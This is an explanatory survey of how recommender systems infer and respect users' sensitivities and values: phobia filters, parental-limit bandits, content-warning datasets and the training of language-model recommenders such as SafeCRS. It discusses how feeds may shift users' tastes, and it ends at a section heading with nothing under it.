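# Recommender systems that adapt to users' sensitivities and values, and how they change them

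## How recommenders learn what users want, and what sensitivities and values are

A recommender system is software that picks and orders items, such as films, posts or products, for a particular user. Suppose a viewer asks a film service to leave out films with violence to animals, and the service does so for a year. This excludes many westerns and war films, because horses and dogs die in them, and city comedies replace them. By the end of the year, the viewer has never had to look away from the screen, but has also lost much of their interest in westerns, a change nobody requested.

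A recommender can learn what upsets a viewer, act on that information, and change the viewer somewhat. Any of these can happen without the others. For example, a system can detect a phobia and ignore it, or change a person's tastes without having any information about what that person finds important.

### From a pool of items to a ranked list

*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2023) describes a design that many large recommenders share. The operator starts with a pool of items and removes those that break the platform's rules. When a user opens the app, a fast, rough step narrows the pool, which can contain billions of items, to a few hundred or a few thousand candidates. A slower model scores each candidate for that user, and the highest-scoring candidates make up the list. Many systems then add a re-ranking pass, which compares the selected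 items with one another and reorders them, for instance so that one topic does not fill the screen.

Modern recommenders grew out of collaborative filtering, which assumes that people who agreed in the past will agree again. If a thousand other people liked the same ten films as a viewer, and most of them also liked an eleventh, the system recommends the eleventh. This is convenient because the system needs no information about what happens in the film. But a viewer who wants to avoid animal deaths may be offered a film in which a dog drowns, because the system cannot detect the scene from ratings unless enough similar viewers marked the film down for it. Content-based methods work from descriptions of the items instead, so they can use a tag such as "an animal dies" if somebody has supplied one.

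The social network X (2026) has published code for its "For You" feed, which makes the scoring step unusually easy to inspect. A model takes the user's history and predicts, for each candidate post, the probability of fifteen actions, among them liking, replying, sharing, lingering, blocking the author and reporting the post. The score is a weighted sum:

score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

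Weights are positive for likes and shares and negative for blocks and reports. In an invented example, a like has a weight of 1, a reply 10 and a block −50. A photo of a friend's garden, with a 20% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, scores 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30. A clip of a man beating a dog, with a 5% chance of a like, an 8% chance of a reply and a 0.4% chance of a block, scores 0.05 + 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.65. The clip ranks higher, even though all the replies to it may be angry.

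In August 2026, X added to its published code the working weights it uses to score posts. According to *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), copying a link counts forty times as much as a like, so a 1% chance of a copied link adds as much to a post's score as a 40% chance of a like. The model only predicts what users will do, and someone at the company chose how much more a copied link should count than a like.

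Recorded behaviour such as clicks, watch time, likes and replies is usually called engagement. Most feeds rank largely by predicted engagement, though they also use other signals, such as the credibility of a source. The operator then retrains the model on how users respond to the ranked list. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) describes this as a loop from behaviour to data to algorithm to exposure and back to behaviour. A small early difference, such as a viewer abandoning one western because the phone rang, can grow on each pass.

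### Why behaviour is weak evidence of what a person values

Platforms rely on behaviour mainly because they have many orders of magnitude more data on it than they could collect by asking users. But behaviour and underlying preference can diverge, and Stray and colleagues list cognitive biases, missing information, coercion and lowered expectations among the reasons. Even the time a person spends on an item depends on whether it was the first result they opened and how fast they read, so a long visit doesn't necessarily mean they were satisfied.

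Lerman adds a reason why the error should lean towards fast, automatic reactions, which psychologists distinguish from slower, deliberate judgement. Fast reactions, such as anger, fear and envy, come more often and vary less from person to person. They are therefore easier to predict, and a model judged on its predictions will fit them best. When the viewer stares, appalled, at the clip of the beaten dog for forty seconds, the system records only the viewing time. How much harm follows depends on how often fast reactions differ from considered judgement. That surely varies, and for a choice between two songs they perhaps hardly ever differ. Lerman's paper offers a framework and a research agenda and does not measure the difference, but other researchers have measured gaps between what feeds promote and what their users say they value.

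The obvious remedy is to ask people. Facebook has asked users whether individual posts were worth their time, and YouTube asks how satisfied they were with earlier recommendations. Few users see these questions, so platforms train a model to predict how everyone else would have answered and rank partly by its predictions. These predictions are a second proxy, and the survey answers are also flawed, because wording affects them and people like to look good. Financial incentives are another obstacle. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults designed news feeds for imagined users, and their reflections point to platforms' incentives as the reason engagement metrics persist.

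### Preference, value and sensitivity

A preference is what a person would choose or rate higher among given items at a given time. A value is a general aim that a person considers important across situations, such as caring, tradition or achievement. A sensitivity is a kind of content that a particular person wants to avoid because it distresses them or offends their convictions. *SafeCRS* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a project on conversational recommenders, treats sensitivities as limits specific to each user. Its examples include a phobia of needles, a history of self-harm and religious restrictions. Ordinary content moderation doesn't account for these individual differences because it applies one rule to everybody.

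Suppose the viewer from the opening example loves gore. Most nights they watch a slasher film to the end and give it five stars, so their behaviour and their preferences both favour recommending more gore. But they also tell a friend that they wish they watched less of it, because it takes up evenings they would rather spend with their children. This wish is a meta-preference, a preference about one's own preferences, and it reflects a value, care for the family. Gore is not one of this viewer's sensitivities, but the death of a dog still is. The recommender should therefore never show them a slasher film that opens with a dead dog, even though it would predict that they will watch the film and rate it highly.

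A system that has only the viewing log will recommend gore to this person, and adding their star ratings will increase its confidence in that recommendation. Better prediction does not help, because neither the log nor the ratings record the person's sensitivities or values.

### Schwartz's nineteen values

Most research on values now uses the model that the psychologist Shalom Schwartz first set out in 1992, with ten values. In *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012) divide the same range of values into nineteen. They define values as goals that hold across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in a person's life. The theory traces all of them to three needs found in every society: the body's needs, the need to deal with other people, and the group's need to survive. The table follows the order they proposed.

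| Group | Values and the goal of each |
|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction of thought (freedom to cultivate one's own ideas); self-direction of action (freedom to determine one's own actions); stimulation (excitement and novelty); hedonism (pleasure) |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement (success by social standards); power–dominance (control over people); power–resources (control over material and social resources); face (protecting one's public image) |
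| Conservation | Personal security (safety in one's immediate surroundings); societal security (stability in the wider society); tradition (keeping cultural, family or religious customs); conformity to rules (compliance with laws and obligations); interpersonal conformity (not upsetting or harming others); humility (recognising one's insignificance in the larger scheme) |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence–caring (devotion to the welfare of one's own group); benevolence–dependability (being reliable and trustworthy within it); universalism–concern (equality, justice and protection for all people); universalism–nature (preserving the natural environment); universalism–tolerance (accepting those who differ from oneself) |

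Hedonism, face and humility lie on the borders between groups, so researchers who need every value in exactly one group must choose where to put them. The table uses the same placement as *Personal Values and Psychological Well-Being Among Emerging Adults*.

The values in the table form a circle, with the last next to the first. Neighbouring values are compatible, so one action can serve both, but pursuing a value usually gets in the way of those opposite it. Defying an authority, for example, serves both self-direction and stimulation but goes against conformity. Openness to change is therefore opposite conservation, and self-enhancement is opposite self-transcendence. Because the values shade into one another, Schwartz calls the cuts between them arbitrary, and a researcher can work with four, ten or nineteen values. Their order is fixed in the theory, but the distances between them need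 not be equal.

If the circle also holds for posts, a feed that ranks tradition higher will tend to rank novelty lower, even if the user didn't intend that. But the theory is about people's motives, so whoever builds the feed would need to check whether posts follow the same pattern.

Researchers measure the nineteen values with the revised Portrait Values Questionnaire. It has 57 items, three for each value, and most people finish it in four to eight minutes. Each item is one sentence about what matters to another person. *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) gives "It is important to her never to annoy anyone" as an example for conformity. Respondents rate how much that person is like them on a six-point scale from "not like me at all" to "very much like me". People are reluctant to call any value unimportant, so four of the six points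 are for degrees of similarity, where fine distinctions are needed.

The questionnaire never uses the word "values" because, as Schwartz and Cieciuch (2022) explain, many people have never put their values into words but can still recognise them in someone else. Each score is usually read relative to the person's other scores. A 5 for caring shows that caring is a priority if the person marks 3 for everything else, but not if they mark 5 for everything.

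The questionnaire is fairly reliable. Schwartz and Cieciuch tested it on 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups and found that it measured fifteen of the nineteen values reliably in the vast majority of groups, and two more in most of them. *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that it measured all nineteen consistently among 9,590 Chinese participants. But it relies on self-report, and people who describe themselves as caring may still behave otherwise.

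A profile of a person's values also doesn't show their sensitivities. Of the nineteen values, universalism–nature is probably the closest to the viewer's request, but its definition covers the natural environment, not sparing dogs. None of the nineteen corresponds to a phobia of needles.

### How a system learns a sensitivity and where it can act

The most direct way for a recommender to learn what users want is for them to state it, by ticking a box, muting a word or writing it into a request. This takes effort, requires users to foresee what will bother them, and leaves a record. Milano, Taddeo and Floridi (2020), in *Recommender systems and their ethical challenges*, point out that a filter against some kind of content reveals that the user may find it distressing. Most people who block scenes of sexual assault, for example, would not want advertisers to know.

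A system can also infer sensitivities from what users say or do. A parent who asks for a film for an eight-year-old implies a limit on gore. Behaviour is harder to interpret, because someone who skips every film with spiders may be afraid or just bored, and people often look longest at what frightens them. A wrong inference can expose someone with a phobia to spiders, or hide films from someone without one, who may never learn why. A user's sensitivity profile is the system's record of their sensitivities, whether stated or inferred.

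Someone other than the user can also set the limit, such as a parent, the platform, a religious body or the state. Milano and colleagues discuss a proposal to filter recommendations by the generally accepted norms of a region. Such a filter protects privacy because it needs no data about the individual, but for the same reason it can be quite wrong about what the individual wants. They also warn that a government could use such a filter to keep citizens from seeing political material.

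Once the system has a profile, it can apply it when selecting candidates, by searching only among films without the tag the user wants to avoid. It can also filter matching items out of those it has gathered, or re-rank the list so that they appear lower. X's feed filters out posts that contain a user's muted words before it scores anything. Muting words is imprecise, however. If a user mutes "dog", an uncaptioned photograph of a dead dog still gets through, while a post that mentions a rescued dog is hidden. Hao and colleagues use tags that volunteers attach to films on the site Does the Dog Die, and in their scheme a single matching tag rules out a film, however mild it is otherwise.

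Filtering suits a phobia or a religious prohibition, where even one unwanted item is a failure. Re-ranking suits wishes that come in degrees, such as a viewer's wish for less gore. It also suits values, because people trade them off against one another. Neither method can protect a user from a scene that nobody tagged, because both depend on labels.

### Following a change and causing one

People's tastes change regardless of what a recommender shows them, as they grow older, have children, lose someone or make a friend who loves opera. A recommender that retrains on recent behaviour will follow such changes, as a good one should. An induced preference shift is a change that the recommender itself caused, by what it showed and what it left out. The two kinds of change can also reinforce each other, when a slight new taste leads to more exposure, which strengthens the taste.

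A viewer's log can show the same decline in westerns over a year whether the viewer tired of them or forgot about them because they stopped appearing. To tell these cases apart, a researcher needs the baseline trajectory, which is how the viewer's tastes would have developed under some other, reference system. Nobody can observe that for one person. Stray and colleagues think the cases are difficult to separate without experiments on the platform itself, which can randomly assign users to different feeds. They also note the limits of a popular substitute, in which researchers program bots to click on one topic and watch the feed fill up with it. Because a bot has no tastes to change, this method can show how a feed responds to a user but not how it affects the user's tastes.

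Some of the changes that recommenders cause in users are welcome, as when someone asks a music service to help them get into jazz. Stray and colleagues use "manipulation" only for unwanted changes, whether or not anyone intended them. Intention is a poor guide because a system that maximises engagement over a long period can gain by making its users more predictable, even if nobody planned it. The size of the change also matters. Schwartz and Cieciuch describe a person's ranking of values as relatively enduring, whereas a taste for westerns can fade within months. Evidence that a feed changed what people watch therefore doesn't show that it changed what they consider important.

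## Early ethical filters for films, books and games

Early work on this problem mostly asked whether a recommender should recommend everything its users would like, and left aside whether it changes them. In 2009, Rodriguez and Watkins proposed an ambitious recommender whose purpose is to help people find satisfaction through deep engagement in the world. Milano and colleagues consider this unfeasible in practice, since millennia of reflection haven't settled what a good life is. Tang and Winoto (2016), in *I should not recommend it to you even if you will like it*, made the more modest proposal of keeping the ordinary recommender and letting users screen out items that are unsuitable for whoever will be watching.

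Tang and Winoto's example is a family of four who share one account at a film rental service. The parents give high ratings to *Schindler's List* and the Bourne films, so the service recommends *The Kite Runner* and the fourth *Mission: Impossible*. But the children are fifteen and twelve, and *The Kite Runner* contains the rape of a child. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI & Agency*, a teaching case that reprints the scenario, keeps their description of the two films as "algorithmically appropriate but not ethically appropriate". The prediction may be good, because the parents would probably enjoy both films, but the service treats four people as one user. Age ratings don't help much either, since both films are rated PG-13, a label that doesn't distinguish sexual violence from action scenes.

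To test whether people judge recommendations this way, Tang and Winoto ran an experiment with 111 participants. They varied several morally relevant features of potentially harmful content in films, books and games, and asked how appropriate it would be to recommend the items to teenagers and to adult couples. Participants took ethics into account, and the strength of their aversion varied. Gender played a key role in their judgements, as it had in earlier studies. If men and women disagree about what is appropriate, one fixed filter will be wrong for many people, which is a reason to let users adjust it. The study was a small pilot, though, and participants judged what was proper for a teenager or a couple, which may differ from what would upset that teenager or couple.

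Tang and Winoto propose a two-layer system. The first layer is an ordinary recommender. The second, which the user turns on, removes recommendations that conflict with the ethical preferences they have specified. A parent could turn it on when the children are in the room and off when they leave. The design should work with almost any recommender because it does not change the first layer, but it may leave few recommendations. If seven of the ten recommended films fail the filter, the family is left with three, and the next list may be no better because the first layer is still fitting the parents' ratings.

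### A recommender that learns a parent's limits

Users of Tang and Winoto's filter have to specify what it should remove. Nicholas Mattei, then a researcher at IBM, told the technology site VentureBeat in 2018 that explicit rules are easy to define, but that people can't always write down every rule a machine would need for the vast amount of material online. His team therefore built a film recommender that learns limits from examples. A parent marks films as suitable or unsuitable, and the system learns the child's taste while trying to stay within the limits it has inferred.

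The method is a contextual bandit, named after the slot machine. A gambler with several machines to choose from must spend some coins to learn which pays best, and wants to spend the rest on that one. A recommender has a similar problem, because it learns how someone rates a film only by recommending it. "Contextual" means that the system receives a description of each case before it chooses.

Balakrishnan, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018), in *Incorporating Behavioral Constraints in Online AI Systems*, set up their film test the opposite way round from what one might expect. A film comes up, described by its genres, and the system chooses which of a hundred users to recommend it to. It works as follows:

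1. In a teaching phase, the system pairs films with users, and a teacher standing in for the parent answers "allowed" or "not allowed" each time. From these answers it estimates, for each user, how much each genre counts for or against permission.
2. The teacher leaves and the recommendation phase begins. The system now also keeps a second set of genre weights for each user, which predicts enjoyment.
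3. When a film arrives, the system draws each weight at random from the range it considers plausible. This technique, Thompson sampling, makes it explore. Where the system knows little about a user the range is wide, so that user sometimes comes out on top and gets a try.
4. It combines the two predictions into one score for each user and recommends the film to the user with the highest score.
5. It observes that user's rating and updates the enjoyment weights. It gets no further feedback on the limits.

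The score in the fourth step is a weighted average:

score = σ × predicted enjoyment + (1 − σ) × predicted permission

At σ = 0 the system follows only the limits, and at σ = 1 only taste. In an example with invented numbers, a thirteen-year-old would love a horror comedy (enjoyment 0.9) but is almost certainly not allowed to watch it (permission 0.1), while an adult would like it fairly well (0.6) and is allowed to watch it (0.9). With σ at 0.25, the child scores 0.30 and the adult 0.83, so the film goes to the adult. With σ at 0.75, the child scores 0.70 and the adult 0.68, so the film goes to the child. Enough predicted enjoyment can therefore outweigh the limit. *Using Contextual Bandits with Behavioral Constraints for Constrained Online Movie Recommendation* (2018) describes IBM's demonstration of the system, in which parents set this balance with a slider. The demonstration could also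 highlight which features of a film fitted the limits and which suggested a high rating.

For the test, Balakrishnan and colleagues took the hundred most active users and the thousand most-rated films from MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings. They filled in the missing ratings by collaborative filtering. MovieLens has no information about parental limits, so they invented some. They assigned each user an age band at random, in proportion to the US population, and decided which genres were off limits for each band. A film was ruled out if any of its genres was off limits. The system learned the limits from 200 films and then made 50,000 recommendations using other films.

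The table gives the results after 100,000 randomly chosen teaching examples. The violation rate is the share of recommended items that break the user's content limits. Regret is the average gap between the reward the system earned and the most it could have earned, so lower is better. The first row shows a comparison system that had the exact rules and could not break them.

| Setting | Violations in 50,000 | Violation rate | Average regret |
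|---|---|---|---|
| Exact rules supplied | 0 | 0% | 0.229 |
| σ = 0 (limits only) | 0 | 0% | 0.277 |
| σ = 0.25 | 0 | 0% | 0.222 |
| σ = 0.50 | 212 | 0.4% | 0.193 |
| σ = 0.75 | 2,417 | 4.8% | 0.181 |
| σ = 1 (taste only) | 27,654 | 55% | about 0.18 |

A recommender that ignored the limits broke them more than half the time, with almost no gain over σ = 0.75. At σ = 0.25, the system broke no limits and had slightly lower regret than the one with the exact rules. The lower regret is probably noise, although Balakrishnan and colleagues treat it as meaningful. The comparison system never used the teaching examples, yet its regret varied from 0.215 to 0.229 between sets of runs.

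The system broke far fewer limits when it learned from random examples than when it used Thompson sampling in the teaching phase too, which surprised the team. With Thompson sampling, it made 542 violations at σ = 0.25 after 100,000 examples, hardly fewer than the 572 after 5,000. A likely explanation is that Thompson sampling soon concentrates on pairings it expects the teacher to allow, and so sees too few of the forbidden ones. With only 5,000 random examples, or about fifty per user, the system made 258 violations, a rate of 0.5%. Judging fifty films would be tedious for a parent but not an unreasonable request. The 100,000 examples behind the table amount to a thousand per user.

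The results might not be as good in a real household. The invented limits followed genre exactly, and the system also used genre to describe films. A real parent may object to the rape in *The Kite Runner* without objecting to dramas in general. The reversed set-up also made the limits easier to obey, because a horror film that was off limits to a teenager could go to any of dozens of adults who would enjoy it, which isn't possible when the only viewer is a child.

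In the team's second test, the system was rewarded for choosing the correct dose of warfarin, a blood thinner. Under an invented limit, certain patients were to get none, so the system gave up reward every time it obeyed. At σ = 0.25, it broke the limit about 75 times in every 1,000 decisions. At that rate, a film viewer with a phobia would see an unwanted scene in roughly one of every thirteen films.

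Neither test could detect a change in taste, because the ratings came from a fixed table. A simulated teenager whom the system kept away from horror for 50,000 rounds liked it as much at the end as at the beginning.

### Whose interests a filter leaves out

Tang and Winoto's filter considers only its users, and IBM's recommender also considers a parent. Milano and colleagues object that such "user-centred" approaches judge a recommendation only from the position of those who receive it. Recommendations also affect the companies that run the system, the people who supply the items, and society at large. Sometimes they affect a third person, as when someone looks for a birthday present for a friend. The shop's profile describes the buyer, so it cannot show whether a novel about a drowned child would upset the friend.

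Milano and colleagues give the example of some online shops, which push unpopular items so that less stock goes unsold. Engineers model this as a "bias" added to an otherwise accurate system. Milano and colleagues think that the seller may have a legitimate interest here, and that calling it a bias makes it harder to ask how much weight that interest should have against the buyer's. *Ethical Aspects of Multi-stakeholder Recommendation Systems*, also by them, examines who the stakeholders are and how a recommendation takes account of their interests.

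The objection seems weak against a content filter that one person chooses for a phobia, but it grows stronger as a filter covers more people or more public matters. A director whose war film includes one dying horse loses a viewer whenever someone blocks animal deaths. Losing one household hardly matters, and viewers have no duty to sit through two hours of distress for a director's sake. But if a large service switched the same filter on for everyone, it could affect which films find an audience and perhaps which ones get made. News filters raise a further problem, because citizens have some interest in what their neighbours know. Even if the objection is accepted, someone would still have to decide how much a director's audience counts against a viewer's peace of mind.

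### When users must write their own rules

IBM's method needs a teacher and a learner, but most people use recommender systems alone and would have to set their own limits. Mattei saw this difficulty and said of users' stated wishes that "if you can express them, you can also override them". A viewer who sets the slider towards restraint one day can move it back the next. VentureBeat suggested that users might let a friend or relative control the rules, as some technology executives had tried. This would provide the second person the method needs, but users would have to tell that person what they were trying not to watch.

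Milano and colleagues argue that such filters shift responsibility for protection from the company to users, who may have control only in name. Even strong-willed users may not manage to protect themselves. Those who understand the settings get more protection than those who don't, which is also a problem with the controls on commercial platforms.

Later systems reduce the work by training language models on users' limits. In *Individual ethics and dispositions in the digital world*, Donati, Gozzano and colleagues (2026) instead derive the rules from a person's answers to everyday dilemmas. The rules would guide a digital assistant acting for its owner in small matters, such as whether to suggest ethically sourced products over cheaper ones. The assistant would act only within the law.

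They build on an existing questionnaire with thirteen scenarios. In one, ripe fruit hangs in a private park, the gate is open and nobody is around. The user says whether they would go in and take some, then scores four possible reasons for the choice from 1 to 5: its consequences for others, its consequences for themselves, social norms, and their own experience. Whoever designed the scenario has already given each action scores on the same four scales, which the user need not see. The model compares the two sets:

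similarity = sum of the smaller score in each pair ÷ sum of the larger score in each pair

In the paper's example, the designer gives taking the fruit the scores 1, 4, 1 and 3, and a user who would take it answers 1, 5, 1 and 5. The similarity is 9 ÷ 12 = 0.75, which is above the example's threshold of 0.7, so the answer counts as consistent. The model then stores a disposition, which records that this person picks the action with scores 1, 4, 1 and 3 in this kind of setting with these options. In a new situation, the assistant can look for the stored disposition whose setting and options are closest. For instance, when someone in a wheelchair wants to swap places in an electronic queue, the assistant would agree if its owner had chosen a similar action in a similar setting.

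This means a lone user doesn't have to write rules. Because the dispositions refer to reasons rather than to particular items such as fruit, they could in principle also apply more widely than IBM's genre weights. But Donati and colleagues offer a formal model and collected no data, so nobody knows how often its guesses would be right. They assume that people act consistently in similar situations, and they do not specify how an assistant should choose when no stored disposition fits exactly.

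The consistency check also favours conventional reasons. Suppose a user would take the fruit to feed a hungry neighbour, and answers 5, 1, 3 and 3. The similarity falls to 6 ÷ 15 = 0.4, and the model stores nothing. Users whose ethics differ from the designer's may therefore end up with the emptiest profiles, although they probably need them most.

Mattei's difficulty also remains, in a different form. The questionnaire asks people how they would act, and Donati and colleagues say they want to describe moral behaviour without prescribing it. A viewer who loves slasher films but wishes to watch fewer of them would truthfully answer that they would play one, so an assistant with that profile would play it for them.

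## Film and game recommendations that respect phobias and trauma

IBM's team had to invent its parental limits because MovieLens records how much people liked a film, but not what in it might upset them. In *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems*, Kovacs, Kazemian and colleagues (2025) added that information by matching the films to entries on the website Does the Dog Die. Its visitors vote yes or no on 137 questions, such as "Does a parent die" and "Are needles/syringes used". A film carries a warning if at least three-quarters of the votes on a question are yes, and counts as free of it if at least three-quarters are no. The combined dataset covers 32,604 films, 162,541 users and almost 23 million ratings.

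Their second dataset comes from Archive of Our Own, a fan fiction site. Many of the tags on its stories serve as warnings, and earlier researchers had sorted these tags into 36 kinds. Kovacs and colleagues collected the "kudos", or likes, that 1.3 million readers had given to 306,111 stories.

Ratings are a poor substitute for content warnings. Films with blood or gore average only 0.15 stars less than films without, a difference far too small for a system to identify from ratings the films it should keep from someone who faints at the sight of blood. Of 1,000 randomly chosen users, only 57% gave films without blood or gore a higher average rating. Fan fiction with a pornography warning received about 35 more kudos on average than fan fiction without one.

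### Whether ordinary recommenders push upsetting material

Kovacs and colleagues cite press reports that YouTube kept showing fertility advertisements to infertile women who had tried to opt out, and that TikTok recommended videos about eating disorders. To test whether standard algorithms do something similar with films and stories, they define amplification for each warning:

amplification = (share of recommended items with the warning ÷ share of items in the user's history with the warning) − 1

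For films, a user's history is the quarter of their films that they rated highest. Suppose animals die in 20% of the films in one viewer's history and in 12 of the 100 films the system recommends. The amplification is 0.12 ÷ 0.20 − 1 = −0.4, so animal deaths are 40% less common in the recommended films than in the viewer's history.

The researchers took 1,000 users from each dataset, gave each user 100 recommendations from each of three algorithms, and averaged the amplification over all the warnings. One algorithm personalised its recommendations using collaborative filtering, one recommended the most popular items, and one picked at random. In both datasets, the personalised algorithm amplified content with warnings the least, and it recommended less of it than users' histories contained. The popularity algorithm amplified it the most for films, and the random algorithm did for fan fiction,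 where warnings are more common.

This is evidence against the idea that personalisation in itself pushes people towards upsetting content. It is weaker evidence about any particular user, because it compares the recommendations with what the person has already watched, not with what they want to avoid. If nothing in a user's history carries a given warning, Kovacs and colleagues count one item as if it did, to avoid dividing by zero. For a viewer who never wants to see an animal die and has no such films among the fifty in their history, the share becomes 2%. If a dog dies in one of the 100 recommended films, the amplification is −50%, which looks like a success even though the viewer wanted no such films.

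The personalised algorithm for fan fiction was also poor at finding stories that readers liked. Its 100 recommendations included 0.3% of the liked stories that the researchers had held back for testing, compared with 1.1% for the popularity list. Its tendency to avoid stories with warnings may therefore have little to do with readers' tastes.

Missing labels are another problem, since nobody had voted on about 79% of the possible pairs of film and warning. An algorithm that favours obscure films can therefore seem to recommend less disturbing ones only because few people have checked them. More votes wouldn't settle every case, because people disagree about what needs a warning. In *If there's a Trigger Warning, then where's the Trigger?* (2024), annotators read individual passages and decided whether each needed one. They agreed unanimously that 55% did not and that 9% did, but split on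 the remaining third or more. They tended to agree on very graphic passages and to disagree when the disturbing content was only implied or happened in a fantasy world. A filter that uses such labels therefore relies on other people's judgement of what is too disturbing.

### Turning a sensitivity into a number

To build SafeCRS, Hao and colleagues first used a language model to help group the overlapping tags on Does the Dog Die into twenty sensitivity traits, such as "anti-gore", "animal lover", "horror avoider" and a phobia of needles. Each user in their test collection, SafeRec, has a sensitivity profile of just one trait.

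The tags are yes-or-no, so the researchers added a graded source, the parents' guide on the film site IMDb. It grades a film from 0 (none) to 3 (severe) in five categories: sex and nudity, violence and gore, profanity, alcohol and drugs, and frightening scenes. Each trait has a set of weights for how much each category matters to someone with that trait. The first part of the risk score is a weighted average of the grades, scaled to run from 0 to 1:

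graded risk = sum of (weight × grade) ÷ (3 × sum of weights)

A film might be rated 2 for violence and 3 for frightening scenes, and a viewer's trait might have illustrative weights of 0.7 for violence and 0.3 for frightening scenes. The weighted sum is 1.4 + 0.9 = 2.3, and since the weights add up to 1, the risk is 2.3 ÷ 3 = 0.77. Hao and colleagues set the limit at 0.66, roughly "moderate" on the guide's scale, so the film is over the limit for this viewer. With the weights they actually use, the same film scores 0.74 for squeamish viewers (1 for violence and 0.3 for frightening scenes) and 0.92 for viewers who avoid horror (0.3 for violence and 1 for frightening scenes).

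The second part is the hard veto:

final risk = the larger of the graded risk and the tag (1 if any tag for the trait applies, otherwise 0)

The veto is necessary because none of the five categories covers the death of a dog. For animal lovers, all five weights are zero and only the tags count. But the veto can also be too broad. The tags for animal lovers include "Does a dragon die", so a film in which a knight kills a dragon gets the maximum risk, the same as one in which somebody beats a dog to death. The tags for the squeamish include "blood/gore", which applies to 6,121 of the films in the dataset that Kovacs and colleagues built. For those films, the graded score makes no difference, and a viewer who can cope with a nosebleed cannot tell the system.

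Risk is calculated differently for games. The ESRB, the industry's ratings board in North America, gives each game an age rating and descriptors such as "Blood and Gore". If a descriptor matches the user's trait, the risk depends only on the age rating: 0.2 for games suitable for everyone, 0.6 for Teen, 0.8 for Mature and 1 for Adults Only. The limit is again 0.66, so a Teen game can never exceed it, whatever its descriptors. In practice, the system mostly avoids Mature games that have a matching descriptor.

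### Training in two stages

In the first stage of training, Hao and colleagues took GPT-4o's recommendation lists, looked up each item's risk and removed those above the limit. They then trained smaller language models to produce the corrected answers in two parts. The first part names the user's sensitivity and lists the omitted titles, with the reason and risk score for each. The second part contains only the remaining recommendations.

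The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several answers to the same request and training makes it more likely to write answers like the better ones. Here the model writes eight lists of recommendations for each request. Each list earns or loses points in three ways:

- **Relevance.** An item earns 1 point if it matches a reference answer, meaning a title that real people recommended in reply to the original request.
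- **Safety.** An item above the user's limit loses points, and loses more the higher it stands: 1 point in first place, 0.5 in third and 0.29 in tenth.
- **Length.** The list gains a bonus if it has exactly ten items and loses points in proportion to how far it misses.

Adding up a list's points for relevance and safety before comparing totals loses information, as *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows with a small example. Suppose a model writes two lists, and each can earn one point for relevance and one for safety. In one case, the first list earns nothing and the second earns one point. In another, the first earns nothing and the second earns both points. The usual method, GRPO, adds the points and then normalises the totals, expressing each as a distance from the average in standard deviations. Both cases give −0.71 and +0.71, so the model gets no more reward for a list that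 is both relevant and safe than for a list that is only one of these. Normalising each reward before adding them gives −1.41 and +1.41 in the second case.

Normalising separately also stops a common event from outweighing a rare one. Matches with the reference answers are rare because people who reply to a request mention only a few of the films that would suit it. Suppose one recommended film in a hundred is a match and one in four is over the limit. When each is measured against its own spread, a match counts for about 10 and a violation for about −1.7, before any adjustment for rank. Without this step, a model could get most of the available reward by recommending gentle films that did not fit the request.

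Weights can still shift the balance between relevance and safety, though less reliably than one might expect. Liu and colleagues found that when one goal is much easier than another, a model often learns the easier one whatever the weights. That may explain why Hao and colleagues report a weight of 30 for relevance and 0.1 for safety, although elsewhere they give 1.0 as the default safety weight. Liu and colleagues recommend a stricter rule, in which one reward counts only after the model has met a threshold on the other. This seems the natural choice for a phobia, since a film that contains what the viewer fears should receive no reward, however relevant it is.

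### What the training achieved

The table shows the violation rate in the first five recommendations and recall at ten, the share of reference answers that appear in the first ten recommendations. Higher recall is better. Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 are open models with 8 billion parameters, small by current standards.

| System | Films: violation rate | Films: recall | Games: violation rate | Games: recall |
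|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 44.5% | 0.113 | 6.3% | 0.036 |
| GPT-5.2 | 35.1% | 0.138 | 4.0% | 0.043 |
| Llama 3.1, untrained | 21.8% | 0.068 | 4.7% | 0.059 |
| Llama 3.1, first stage only | 2.2% | 0.106 | 3.2% | 0.247 |
| Llama 3.1, both stages | 1.2% | 0.111 | 1.9% | 0.291 |
| Qwen3, untrained | 12.5% | 0.027 | 0.9% | 0.014 |
| Qwen3, both stages | 0.1% | 0.095 | 2.3% | 0.300 |

On average, almost two of the five films in a GPT-5.2 list broke the user's limit. The trained Llama model included such a film about once in sixteen lists, but it found about a fifth fewer of the reference films than GPT-5.2. Most of the improvement came from the first training stage, which cut the violation rate from 21.8% to 2.2%. The second stage roughly halved the remaining violations and slightly increased the share of reference films found.

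Hao and colleagues made the limit for counting a film as unsafe stricter, lowering it from 0.66 to 0.50 for both training and testing. Violations in the first ten films fell from 0.9% to 0.5%, even though more films counted as unsafe. Recall fell only slightly, from 0.111 to 0.108.

The results for games are harder to interpret. Recall rose fivefold for Llama, but much of that gain probably came from learning which titles are in the catalogue, because a recommended game outside it cannot match anything. This also makes untrained models look safe. Untrained Qwen3 had a violation rate of only 0.9%, lower than after training, but it hardly ever recommended a game in the catalogue.

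Hao and colleagues also report a score that gives more weight to violations near the top of the list. For the Qwen models, these scores and the reported violation rates cannot both be right. Each violation adds at most 1 to the score, so the average score cannot exceed the average number of violations per list. At Qwen3's violation rate of 0.13%, a list of five films contains 0.0065 violations on average, yet the reported score is 0.039. For a smaller Qwen model, the maximum possible average score is 0.0055, but the reported score is 0.32. The violation rate is the safer figure to use, partly because human raters checked it in an audit of 150 cases. They judged about 0.4% of the films that these two models recommended to be unsafe for the user.

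The violation rate probably leaves out films that have no complete record in the database. Such films made up about 5% of the trained Qwen3's top-ten recommendations. The researchers say they treat these films as unsafe, so that a model can't avoid the penalty by recommending obscure titles. But the reported violation rate for the top ten is 0.2%, so it cannot include them. If they all counted as violations, the rate would be about 5%, still far below GPT-5.2's.

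### How far the test resembles a real request

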